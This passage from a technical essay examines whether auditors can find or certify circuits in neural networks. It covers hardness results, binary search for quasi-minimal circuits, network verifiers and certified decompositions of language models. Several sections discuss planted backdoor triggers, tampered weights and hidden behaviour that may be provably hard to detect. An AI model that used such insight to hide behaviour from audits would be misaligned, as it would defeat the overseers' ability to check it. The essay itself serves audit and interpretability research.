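A fixed-parameter method for these quantities would therefore also solve the clique problem, the standard W[1]-hard problem. So the circuit search is W[1]-hard even when depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the largest weight, the largest bias and the circuit size are all small at once. Adolfi and colleagues don't limit layer width, because limiting both width and depth would make the whole network small.

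In a model with ten million neurons, an exhaustive search over sets of three neurons has to test about 1.7 × 10^20 sets. If the model has 10^12 weights, testing every set on a single token takes 1.7 × 10^32 steps, or about half a million years at 10^19 steps a second.

Coarser components make exhaustive search realistic. If an auditor divides the model into 100 large blocks and looks for circuits of five, there are about 75 million candidates to test, and one AI chip running at its peak rate could test them all on one token in 21 hours. But each block would contain about 10 billion weights, and the auditor would still have to find out what that block does.

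### Near-smallest circuits

An auditor might accept a circuit somewhat larger than necessary. Adolfi and colleagues describe the hard questions in their abstract as inapproximable under additive, multiplicative and probabilistic schemes, but the multiplicative result for sufficient circuits in their appendix is narrower than this suggests.

They rule out a polynomial-time approximation scheme there. Such a scheme would achieve any approximation factor above 1 that the user chooses, such as 1.1 or 1.01, but would need more computation for factors closer to 1. Their proof does not rule out a fast method with a factor of 2.

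Because no such scheme exists, no polynomial-time method can always come within a fixed number of neurons, say 50, of the smallest circuit. If one could, combining it with exhaustive search would give a circuit within any chosen factor above 1 of the smallest size. An excess of 50 neurons is a small percentage of a large circuit, and small circuits can be found in polynomial time by trying every subset up to a fixed size.

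Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard conjectures, no fast method for ablation, patching, necessary circuits or clamping can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the smallest. Clamping is a variant of ablation that holds neurons at a chosen value instead of removing them. If removing five neurons is enough to disable a behaviour, no fast method is guaranteed to find a set of at most 50, or even 500, on every network. So if an auditor's heuristic finds a set of 500 neurons whose removal disables the behaviour, the auditor can't conclude that the behaviour is widely spread through the model.

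They also consider three ways in which a method might be allowed to fail occasionally:

- It always runs in polynomial time and is right in all but a small number of cases.
- It makes random choices and is right with high probability on every input.
- It is always right, and runs in polynomial time with high probability.

If standard conjectures hold, all three are impossible for the hard questions. However, the theorem counts a method as failing in only "a small number of cases" if the number of networks it fails on grows slowly with network size. The number of possible networks grows exponentially, so a method that failed on 1% of them would not be covered. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about methods that work on most networks, and it doesn't settle whether trained networks are among the easy ones.

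### Circuits that must work on every input

All of this applies even when the auditor cares about only a single input. For that case, there is at least a well-developed tool, the SAT solver, which searches for values of yes-or-no variables that make a logical formula true. SAT solvers often succeed on formulas with millions of clauses, even though the problem is NP-complete.

To use a SAT solver, an auditor gives each neuron a variable that is true if the circuit keeps it. Other variables represent the bits of each activation. The formula's clauses make these bits follow the network's arithmetic on the known input, limit the number of neurons kept, and require the right output. Adolfi and colleagues regard being able to use solvers this way as a practical advantage of the NP-complete questions. But the formula grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so one covering every weight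 in a frontier model would have trillions of clauses.

The global question doesn't fit this format, because a SAT solver looks for one set of values that works, while the auditor now needs a circuit that agrees with the model on all inputs. The obvious way to write this as a single formula takes a separate copy of the network's arithmetic for each input, which means 16 copies for the payment network but about 10^90 for a network with 300 input bits. Because the global question is Sigma-2-complete, no other translation can keep the formula to a polynomial size unless Sigma-2 and NP are the same class, which theorists strongly doubt.

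An auditor can alternate between two solvers. The first finds a circuit that matches the model on a list of inputs, and the second searches for an input where the circuit and the model differ and adds it to the list.

In the payment network, suppose the list starts with the ordinary payment (1, 1, 0, 0). The smallest local circuit for this input is the four-neuron circuit from the first section (x1, x2, A and the output). The other solver then finds (0, 0, 1, 1), a payment with the secret code and no valid card, which the full network approves but the four-neuron circuit does not. Matching both inputs takes all seven neurons, so the search ends there, and the smallest global circuit is the whole network.

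On larger networks the process may need exponentially many rounds, and every round involves two hard problems.

Even without searching for the smallest circuit, it can be hard for an auditor to check that removing a single component leaves the output unchanged on every input. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which input variables can be removed from a fixed system without changing any of its decisions. If the system is given as a compact arrangement of logic gates, checking one removal is coNP-complete, even when there are only two possible decisions. Simas's theorems concern input variables, not internal neurons, but a similar argument applies to a single neuron. Suppose the neuron is active only when the input satisfies a complicated logical formula, and the output changes whenever it is active. Removing the neuron is harmless exactly when no input satisfies the formula,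 and deciding that is as hard as SAT.

Simas also shows that the extra difficulty of choosing which inputs to keep arises when some combinations of input values never occur. If every combination can occur, the only smallest set consists of the inputs that can each change the decision on their own, although checking is still hard. If some combinations never occur, several sets may work. For example, if two sensors always agree, one can remove either but perhaps not both. Finding a set within a given size limit is then Sigma-2-complete. Neurons resemble these sensors because the network's input determines all their activations together, and two neurons that always compute the same thing can replace each other.

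The difference between known inputs and all inputs also appears in Simas's experiment with a small digit classifier. The classifier is a decision tree that reads 16 blocks of an image, each at one of four brightness levels. 11 of the blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 different images held back from training, but 15 were necessary across all 4.3 billion combinations of brightness levels. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions. Some of the combinations don't look like handwriting, so a user who only submits scanned digits might never notice the difference, but an attacker could submit anything the system accepts.

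The tree has 121 leaves, each covering a simple box of inputs with a single prediction. Simas could therefore answer the question for all 4.3 billion combinations by comparing at most 7,260 pairs of boxes. A large neural network has no comparably short list of cases to check.

### Questions with fast answers

Adolfi and colleagues also identify problems that a fast method can solve. One is finding concept neurons, which they call gnostic neurons. The auditor supplies a set of inputs that contain a concept, a set that don't, and an activation threshold. The method finds any neurons whose activation reaches the threshold on every input in the first set and on none in the second.

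This search only requires running the model on each example and recording the activations. For 2,000 texts of 500 tokens each, a model with 10^12 weights needs about 10^18 steps, or 17 minutes on one chip at its peak rate. In the payment network, the search would find neuron B if the examples included the full secret code, but an auditor who knew the code would have little need for the search. The search tests neurons one at a time, so under superposition it can miss a concept that the model stores across many of them. A neuron can also respond to a concept without affecting what the model does with it.

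Checking robustness is manageable when the chosen set of neurons is small. For 20 neurons and one input token, an auditor can remove every possible subset in about a million runs, which takes about 17 minutes on one chip. For 40 neurons, the same procedure takes 35 years. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the chosen set.

The result is a complete answer for that set, and it includes combinations that tests of single neurons would miss. For example, two neurons may each be enough to produce a behaviour, so only removing both has an effect. The global version is manageable only if the network also has few input neurons, because the auditor must repeat the procedure for every possible input.

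### Finding a breaking point by binary search

The most useful fast method uses binary search to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour.

We can list all n neurons in any order and consider the circuits made of the first neuron, the first two, and so on up to the full network, which shows the behaviour. If the empty network, with every neuron switched off, does not show it, then at some point in the list adding one neuron must turn a failing circuit into a working one.

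A binary search can find a point in the list where adding one neuron makes a failing circuit work. It first tests the circuit made of the first half of the list. If that circuit works, a switch from failing to working must occur in the first half. If it fails, one must occur in the second half. Each further test halves the remaining stretch, until a failing circuit and a working one differ by a single neuron. The working circuit is then quasi-minimal, and that neuron is its breaking point.

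For a billion components, about 30 tests are enough, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. If each test is one run of a model with 10^12 weights on one token, the search takes 3 × 10^13 steps. One chip running at its peak rate would do these in less than a tenth of a second, though loading the weights would take longer.

The payment network shows how much the result depends on the order. For the ordinary payment (1, 1, 0, 0), suppose the list is

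output, A, x1, x2, x3, x4, B.

The first three neurons fail, because without x2 neuron A stays at 0. The first five work, and so do the first four. The search therefore returns the output, A, x1 and x2, with x2 as the breaking point, which happens to be the smallest circuit. Now suppose the list is

x3, x4, B, output, A, x1, x2.

The first three, first five and first six all fail, so the search returns the whole network, again with x2 as the breaking point. Both results are correct, but the longer one shows only that x2 matters to the payment.

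On a large model, a random ordering of the neurons is likely to give a circuit almost as large as the whole network. If a behaviour needs 100 particular neurons and no others, the circuit must include everything in the list up to the last of the 100, which on average is 99% of the way down. To get a small circuit, the auditor needs some idea of which neurons are important and must put them first, but the theorem doesn't show how to identify them.

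Neurons can also counteract each other, so the behaviour may appear and disappear several times along the list. The search still finds a real breaking point, but a much smaller working circuit may exist earlier in the list.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that stronger kinds of minimality take more work to guarantee. To guarantee that each component in a circuit is needed, their method may have to run a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of components in the model, or about 10^18 tests for a billion components.

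The assumption that the empty network fails to reproduce the behaviour also matters. If a payment has a valid card but no funds, the payment network refuses it, and would still refuse it with everything switched off. The empty circuit already matches the model, so there may be no point where a failing circuit becomes a working one. An auditor has to choose a behaviour that a switched-off model doesn't show.

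Adolfi and colleagues also give a version based on patching that avoids this problem. The auditor picks two inputs with different outputs, such as a harmful request that the model refuses and a similar one that it answers. If no activations are copied from the answered request, the model still refuses, and if all of them are copied, it answers. Binary search then finds a set of neurons whose copied activations turn the refusal into an answer, and one neuron in that set whose original activation would restore the refusal.

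The speed of both versions depends on how quickly the auditor can test each circuit. If the inputs are known, the auditor can test a circuit by running the model. If the circuit must match the model on all inputs, each of the 30 tests would itself be a hard problem.

### What this explains about common methods

Adolfi and colleagues argue that these results explain why circuits in experiments often look faithful at first and later turn out not to be. Finding a smallest circuit and guaranteeing agreement on all inputs are both intractable, but finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a few inputs is easy. They therefore expect common heuristics such as ACDC to return circuits that are neither minimal nor faithful on all inputs. ACDC is a widely used program that works backwards from a model's output and deletes connections whose removal makes little difference.

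The argument is plausible, but a hardness theorem can't show what a particular program will return on a particular model.

A theorem by Hadad and colleagues supports part of the argument more directly. Many heuristics are based on a simple procedure that goes through the components once and deletes each one the circuit can do without. Hadad and colleagues prove that this procedure always passes through a quasi-minimal circuit, for any model and any test of faithfulness. A single pass doesn't guarantee more than that, because a component that was necessary when the procedure reached it may become unnecessary after later deletions.

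There is also evidence that circuits depend on the inputs used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes instability as a core limitation of circuit discovery: replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones, or adding and removing a few, can produce a substantially different circuit. This would happen if each search found only what its own examples needed, as Adolfi and colleagues suggest, or if a model contained several equally good circuits, like the two triangles in the graph with edge bd. A larger and more varied set of examples would help in the first case, but in the second the search could keep returning different circuits however many examples the auditor used.

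## Can a decomposition come with a proof, and for how large a model?

An auditor who gives up on finding the smallest circuit may still want a proof that the circuit they have found matches the model on untested inputs. Such proofs rely on network verification, a set of methods engineers have used to check systems such as neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions.

### What a network verifier does

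A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output. The region is usually a box containing every input whose values each lie within a set distance of the matching values in a chosen example. The box contains infinitely many inputs, so sampling cannot cover it.

*Reluplex* (2017) proves that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The difficulty comes from neurons that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Once the verifier fixes each neuron as on or off, only linear equations remain, and those are easy to solve, but n undecided neurons have up to 2^n combinations. The Reluplex method delays these choices as long as possible and often establishes that a neuron can only be on or only off. This let it check properties of a collision-avoidance system made of 45 networks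 with 300 ReLU neurons each, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recounts. But the exponential worst case keeps exact methods of this kind from scaling to large networks, according to the survey *When to Trust AI* (2023).

Faster tools calculate the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. Suppose each input to the payment network can vary continuously within 0.1 of its value in the ordinary payment (1, 1, 0, 0). Then x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so neuron A is always on, and x3 + x4 − 1 lies between −1.2 and −0.8, so neuron B is always 0. The tool therefore doesn't need to consider separate on and off cases for either neuron.

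For an undecided neuron, the tool has to approximate. If the neuron's sum z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. That line is exact at both ends but gives 0.5 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. Such errors can build up over many layers. If the final range contains no unsafe output, the proof is valid. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe or the range may just be too wide.

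The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines both approaches. It computes bounds and, if they are too loose, splits an undecided neuron into its two cases. It repeats this until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. Hadad and colleagues say such tools can handle models with millions of parameters, though transformers remain a major challenge.

### Joining a model to its circuit

A verifier normally checks one network, but an auditor wants to compare two. Hadad and colleagues solve this by placing a copy of the circuit next to the full model and feeding both the same input. In the copy, they hold everything outside the circuit at a fixed value, such as zero. The pair is a single larger network, and the verifier tries to prove that every input z in the region satisfies

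|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ,

where f_G is the model's output, f_C is the circuit's and δ is a chosen tolerance.

In the payment network, the circuit for ordinary payments leaves out x3, x4 and B. At radius 0.1, the final sum A + B − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2 in both the model and the circuit. From these ranges alone, a tool can show only that the two sums differ by at most 0.4. If it also tracks how each sum depends on the inputs, it finds that both equal x1 + x2 − 2, so their difference is zero.

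This certificate remains valid up to radius 0.5. Beyond that, B can switch on, and the largest difference at radius r is 2r − 1. The full secret code is at distance 1 from the ordinary payment, so an auditor could have a correct proof for every radius up to 0.5 and still know nothing about the fraud.

A second kind of certificate concerns the values given to components outside the circuit. Setting these values to zero may put the model in a state it never reaches in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore also keep the circuit's input fixed and let the outside components take any activations that some input in a region would produce in the full model. The joined network then has two inputs, one for the circuit and one that supplies the outside activations.

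### Certified circuits in image classifiers

The experiments used four small vision networks. One classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10), one handwritten digits (MNIST) and one German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth (TaxiNet) estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images. For each circuit, the researchers took three test images on which the model performed well, all from the same class in the classification tasks, and ran the single-pass deletion procedure from the previous section, from output to input.

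One version of the search checked the tolerance only on the three images. The certified version deleted a part only if the verifier could prove that the tolerance held throughout a small region around each image. The researchers then used the verifier to test whether the circuits from the first version were robust, meaning that they also stayed within the tolerance throughout those regions. These are the averages over at least 100 circuits per network:

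| Network | Parts | Sampled circuit | Time | Robust | Certified circuit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits are robust by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the others. The robustness figures exclude the 1 to 5% of cases where the verifier timed out. The comparison also puts sampling at a disadvantage, because its search used only three images. A search that also used perturbed copies of the images would take longer but would probably produce more robust circuits.

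The results depend on what counts as a match. The table uses a limit on the change in one output score. When the researchers instead required the MNIST circuits to keep half of the predicted digit's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. The certified circuits then had 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.

Certifying a circuit over a larger region requires a larger circuit. The table uses a radius of 0.01 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a radius of 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits kept about 29 of the 34 neurons. An auditor who needs a certificate for a wide enough region may therefore be left with almost the whole network.

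Circuits found with fixed outside values were also often fragile when those values could vary. Of the circuits found by setting outside parts to zero, 38 to 58% were robust, and of those found by using average activations, 33 to 63% were. All the circuits found by certified search were again robust, and on MNIST they were smaller, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. But on CIFAR-10 the search took about 90 minutes per circuit and kept 66 of the 72 filters, so it hardly simplified the network.

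A model with 10^12 weights is more than three million times as large as any of the four networks. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 117,000 for TaxiNet, 273,000 for GTSRB, and between 112,000 and 214,000 for CIFAR-10, whose listed sizes are inconsistent.

The search took roughly 20 seconds per part on three of the networks and 41 seconds on CIFAR-10. If a check still took 20 seconds in a model with ten million neurons, one pass over all of them would take over six years, but the binary search from the previous section would need only 24 checks, or eight minutes. The main obstacle is therefore running each check, because current verifiers cannot handle a model that large.

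### Four grades of minimality

A proof that a circuit matches the model does not show that all of its parts are needed. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six nodes. It uses the XOR operation, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, so any bit XORed with itself gives 0. The nodes compute

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
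- v6 = x2 XOR x2 = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the network computes x2. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs x2 on every input.

| Grade | What breaks the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any node or group of nodes | v2, v4 |
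| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v1 |

The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing v1 breaks it but removing v6 changes nothing. (The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is the first five nodes, but removing any one of those breaks the circuit, so that set is also locally minimal.) In the circuit v1, v2, v3, removing any one node breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which works alone. The pair v2, v4 computes x1 XOR x1 XOR x2, which is x2, and neither node can do this alone, but the pair is twice the size of the smallest circuit.

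For the 72 filters of the CIFAR-10 network, binary search reaches the first grade in about seven checks. The second grade takes up to 72 + 71 + … + 1 = 2,628 checks, because the passes must repeat until no single filter can be removed.

A subset-minimal circuit can be found in one pass over the parts, without testing every group of them, if the test of faithfulness is monotonic. This means that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR network, where v1 is faithful but v1 and v2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that a combined test of robustness to inputs and to outside values is monotonic under two conditions. First, the region that supplies the outside values must contain the region of inputs. Second, if some neurons take their activations from one input in that larger region and the rest from another, some single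 input in the larger region must produce the same combination. The second condition is demanding, because a network fails it if any two neurons always compute the same varying value. No single input can give those neurons different values. An auditor would have to show that the model meets this condition before relying on the result.

To get close to the smallest circuit, the researchers look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal from the full model breaks the behaviour. If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. Suppose a behaviour needs neuron a and either of two backups, p and q. Then {a} and {p, q} are blocking sets, so any faithful circuit needs at least two neurons, and {a, p} is enough. In general, the smallest collection that includes a part from every blocking set is a smallest circuit. Finding that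 collection is NP-hard, but solvers often succeed.

On the MNIST network, the researchers looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which meant checking at most 6,579 candidates. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs, the circuit from the single pass matched this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. The number of candidates grows with the cube of the number of parts, so the method only works for small networks or large ones divided into very few parts.

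Some architectures need much less computation to reach the strongest grade. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that process each input feature separately and add up the results. It gives a method for finding the smallest set of input features that guarantees a decision, which is a different problem from finding a circuit. Suppose the output is 5, a negative output would change the decision, and changing four features could lower the output by at most 4, 3, 2 and 1. Fixing the first feature leaves a possible drop of 6, which could change the decision, but fixing the first two leaves a possible drop of only 3. Once the features are sorted by their possible effect, binary search finds the smallest set with a logarithmic number of verifier calls, compared with exponentially many in the worst case for ordinary networks. Language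 models combine their inputs at every layer, so this shortcut does not apply to them.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on transformers' accuracy over all possible inputs instead of a small region, and aimed to use as little computation as possible. The transformers had one attention head, no perceptron block and about 8,300 parameters. Each read four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which allows 16.8 million possible inputs, and had to output the largest.

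Running a model on every input proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 trained models, but takes about 2^47 operations. To shorten the proof, the researchers worked out how the models found the largest number. The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, and it copies whatever it attends to.

Because the head outputs a weighted average of its inputs, a model that succeeds on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, must also succeed on sequences that mix them. Checking only the simpler sequences takes 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and proves that average accuracy is at least 95.3%. Even shorter proofs assume the worst case for some interactions between the numbers. The best of these takes about 2^21 operations but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy.

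The researchers could not much shorten the part of the proof that covers copying, apparently because they did not know how the weights do the copying. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Both findings suggest that proofs can be used to measure how good an explanation is. However, a planted trigger might need only one wrong answer, so even the 95.3% bound, which allows nearly 790,000, may be too weak for an audit.

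Extending this to deeper models is difficult because the proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If an unexplained error could grow by 10% in each of 100 layers, the worst case would be almost 14,000 times the original error, even if real errors mostly cancelled. Gross and colleagues had this problem with just one layer when they replaced several weight matrices with simpler versions. Each replacement introduced a small error, but the worst combination of those errors was so large that the accuracy bound became useless. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical behaviour.

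*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a general test of explanations. The test turns an explanation into a program that computes a performance bound, and a better explanation should give a tighter bound with less work. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later studies obtained useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) and related algebraic operations. These are harder than finding a maximum but are still toy tasks. People wrote the earlier proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder instead, a feature dictionary that can cover several layers at once.

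### Certificates for language models

The largest language model with a published certificate of this kind appears to be Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certified a decomposition of its activations into dictionary features, one layer at a time. They generated paraphrases of a sentence, recorded the activations each produced at one word, and found the smallest box containing all these activations. They then proved an upper bound on the dictionary's reconstruction error for any point in that box.

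The median check took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The number of steps grows with the number of dictionary features times the square of the layer's width. A layer 20,000 activations wide with a dictionary of ten million features would need about 4 × 10^15 steps if we ignore constants, which would take one AI chip four seconds at its peak rate. Size alone would therefore not prevent such checks on a frontier model.

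The checks are limited in what they can prove. An attack that searches for bad points gives a lower limit on the worst error in any activation, and the proof gives an upper limit. For an early layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the median limits were 0.06 and 0.23 when one word changed to a synonym, and 0.19 and 1.9 when another model rephrased the sentence. The proven limit rose with depth in all the models. In GPT-2, the errors found by attack rose too, so loose proofs are not the only reason for the increase.

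Retraining GPT-2's dictionary with the proof in mind lowered the proven limit by about 90% at one middle layer, but made the dictionary somewhat less accurate on the original sentences. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the top 20 throughout the box. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

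In a related example, Gemma 2 2B received a request about how to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features concerned biology, but Ladner and Althoff found a point in the box where none of those four remained in the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features could miss the request. But the search adjusted the activations directly, so it does not show that any real sentence has this effect.

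*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether claims about attention heads, such as which word a head attends to most, can be certified to hold while the numbers representing the input words vary within a small radius. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, as detectors of repeated words. At a radius of 0.0005, one head could be certified on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one, so certificates can reveal differences between seemingly similar heads that don't show up in single examples.

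These certificates also weaken with depth and size. The last column of the table shows the share of cases in which an attack found no violation, which is the most any proof could certify.

| Attention claims | Radius | Certified | No violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

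The time per example rose from about 5 seconds in the first row to 45 minutes in the last. Zhang and colleagues also certified GPT-2 small's next-word prediction from input to output in 20 of 50 cases, or 45 if they considered only the 20 most likely words. But beyond the first layer, they estimate part of the error from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. This makes the results strong evidence rather than strict proofs, although Zhang and colleagues call them sound.

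The regions are also very small. By the paper's calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement word, so the certified region contains no other prompt that a user could type. The paraphrase boxes include other sentences, but only ones close to those the auditor chose, so a prompt with an unknown trigger phrase would probably fall outside them.

Ladner and Althoff propose joining the layer certificates into one for the whole model. For each block of layers, a verifier would have to prove that every activation in the block's input box leads to an activation inside the next block's box. They have not achieved this even for GPT-2, where the box at layer 6 is about five times too small. Enlarging a box makes the guarantee there harder to prove and can force later boxes to grow as well. They suggest that developers could also retrain the model itself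 to keep its activation ranges narrow.

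## Do worst-case hardness results apply to trained models?

Finding the best cut of a weight graph or the smallest circuit behind a behaviour is NP-hard, and proofs about whole models have so far covered only small networks or narrow claims. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can audit a frontier model by taking it apart. That conclusion needs four premises:

- An audit has to answer one of the questions that theorists have proved hard.
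- No easier version of the question would serve the auditor well enough.
- Trained networks are among the hard instances.
- The unproven assumptions behind the hardness results are true.

### Do audits ask the hard questions?

An auditor rarely needs the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues want circuits to be small because a short description is easier to understand and use, but a circuit of 1,200 neurons is about as readable as one of 1,000. The size limit makes the search hard for a known input, because without it the whole network would be a correct answer. Someone looking for a harmful behaviour can skip the search if a rough description is enough to suggest the right test input.

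Ruling out a behaviour is hard even with no size limit, because deciding whether any input in a region leads to an unsafe output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone who claims that a model never does something is answering a question of this kind, whatever decomposition they use.

Fast methods exist mainly for known inputs, where they can find a quasi-minimal circuit or check the robustness of a small set of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast method can find a quasi-minimal circuit that matches the model on every input. They also leave open whether one can find a circuit, of any size, that contains no smaller working circuit, even for a single input.

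They also suggest accepting circuits whose output is close to the model's rather than identical to it, though they warn that continuous outputs don't necessarily make a problem easier. An auditor could also limit the guarantee, for instance to prompts of a certain kind, but would then have to define that kind precisely enough to prove something about it.

So the argument for infeasibility is weak for audits that look for problems, but its strength for audits that try to rule them out depends largely on whether trained networks are hard instances.

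### What the hard instances look like

To prove a problem NP-hard, a theorist needs only one family of difficult networks and can choose every weight in it. Some of these families look nothing like trained networks. Czumaj and Sohler, for example, built a network from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is difficult only if the numbers have very many digits.

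Suppose the list has 1,000 numbers of 8 bits each, so their total is at most 255,000. A program can go through the list once and record which sums are reachable so far. This takes at most about 2.6 × 10^8 steps, compared with 2^1000 for trying every split. Developers usually store weights in 16 bits or fewer, so this source of hardness is mostly absent from real models.

The clique construction for circuits is harder to dismiss because its weights are all 0 or 1 and its biases are small. It is still unusual, because each edge neuron takes input from exactly two other neurons and switches off if either is missing, so nothing can replace a missing part. Trained networks often have backups, and Adolfi and colleagues mention that such redundancy could make the search easier. If one in a million sets of a given size were a sufficient circuit, an auditor could expect to find one after about a million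 random tests. If each test ran a model with 10^12 weights on a single token, a million tests would take one AI chip about 17 minutes at its peak rate.

But the auditor can't easily find out in advance how common sufficient circuits are. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting them exactly is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Random sampling gives an estimate if such circuits are common, but returns zero if they are very rare.

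### Why NP-complete problems are often solvable

SAT solvers show how far typical cases can differ from the worst case. One explanation for their success on large industrial formulas is that these often have a small backdoor, a set of variables that makes the rest of the problem easy once the solver has set them. In a planning problem with 6,783 variables, Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) found a backdoor of 12, which can be set in only 4,096 ways.

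The same programs can nevertheless fail on small formulas, so size is a poor guide to difficulty. A formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, one to a hole, is obviously false, but Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning most solvers use needs exponentially many steps to refute it.

The number of clauses per variable is a better guide to how hard a random 3-SAT formula is to solve. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) found that formulas were hardest at around 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half have a solution, and much easier well above or below that ratio. An auditor would want a similar measure for circuit search that is quick to compute and predicts how long the search will take.

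### Average-case results on networks

Theorists have proved some results about typical networks, usually by assuming random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that in random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a single step of gradient descent (a small move in the direction that changes the output fastest) usually finds a nearby input with the opposite output. Deciding whether a region contains such an input is NP-complete in general, but these inputs are so common in random networks that finding one is easy. The same method could fail to find a backdoor trigger that only one prompt in a million contains, because the output may not show which way to move.

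Daniely and Vardi (2020) studied learning, which means predicting a network's behaviour from examples. Under an unproven hardness assumption, they showed that no efficient method can learn most one-hidden-layer networks with normally distributed weights if it must work for every distribution of inputs. The theorem doesn't apply directly to audits, because an auditor can read the weights, but it shows that random-looking weights don't make every question about a network easy.

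Graph-cut problems are fairly easy in typical cases, because computing λ₂ is enough to confirm that a layer with random weights has no good cut.

Trained weights are not random, however, and training could make a question easier or harder. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have structure that lets general-purpose heuristics work well, but say the evidence so far "speaks against this". They cite experiments in which different heuristics gave conflicting results, circuits failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, and performance varied widely between tasks and settings.

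Failures and disagreements among circuit-finding heuristics don't show that trained networks are hard instances. A heuristic can fail because the search is hard, because the model has no small circuit for the behaviour, or because the researchers chose a poor measure of faithfulness. Two heuristics can also disagree because a model has several equally good circuits. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the best circuit, which the experiments usually don't reveal. Adolfi and colleagues are still right that nobody should assume trained networks have structure that makes the search easy.

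### When someone chose the weights

All of this concerns networks that ordinary training produces. If a developer or an intruder may have tampered with the weights, the auditor can't assume the model is typical, and evidence from thousands of honestly trained models may not apply to it.

NP-hardness alone doesn't help an attacker much. It implies that hard instances exist if P and NP differ, but not how to produce one that also works as a useful model. Cryptography studies problems that are hard on average and that someone can generate on purpose. Under cryptographic assumptions, hidden behaviour can be provably hard to detect. An auditor who suspects tampering therefore needs evidence of how the model was made, such as training records, as well as the weights.

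### Which assumptions failed in 2026

The NP-hardness results still stand, because they depend only on P and NP being different. Several stronger assumptions fell in October 2026:

| Assumption | Status | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Open | Hardness of finding best cuts and smallest circuits |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Open | Hardness of finding small circuits in shallow networks |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | Estimates of how slow exact searches must be |
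| 3SUM hypothesis | False | Quadratic lower bounds for some problems with fast methods |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | False | Cubic lower bounds for some problems with fast methods |

(FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems.)

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis independently, within about a day of each other. Both algorithms count the solutions of a formula with n variables and clauses of a fixed maximum length. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

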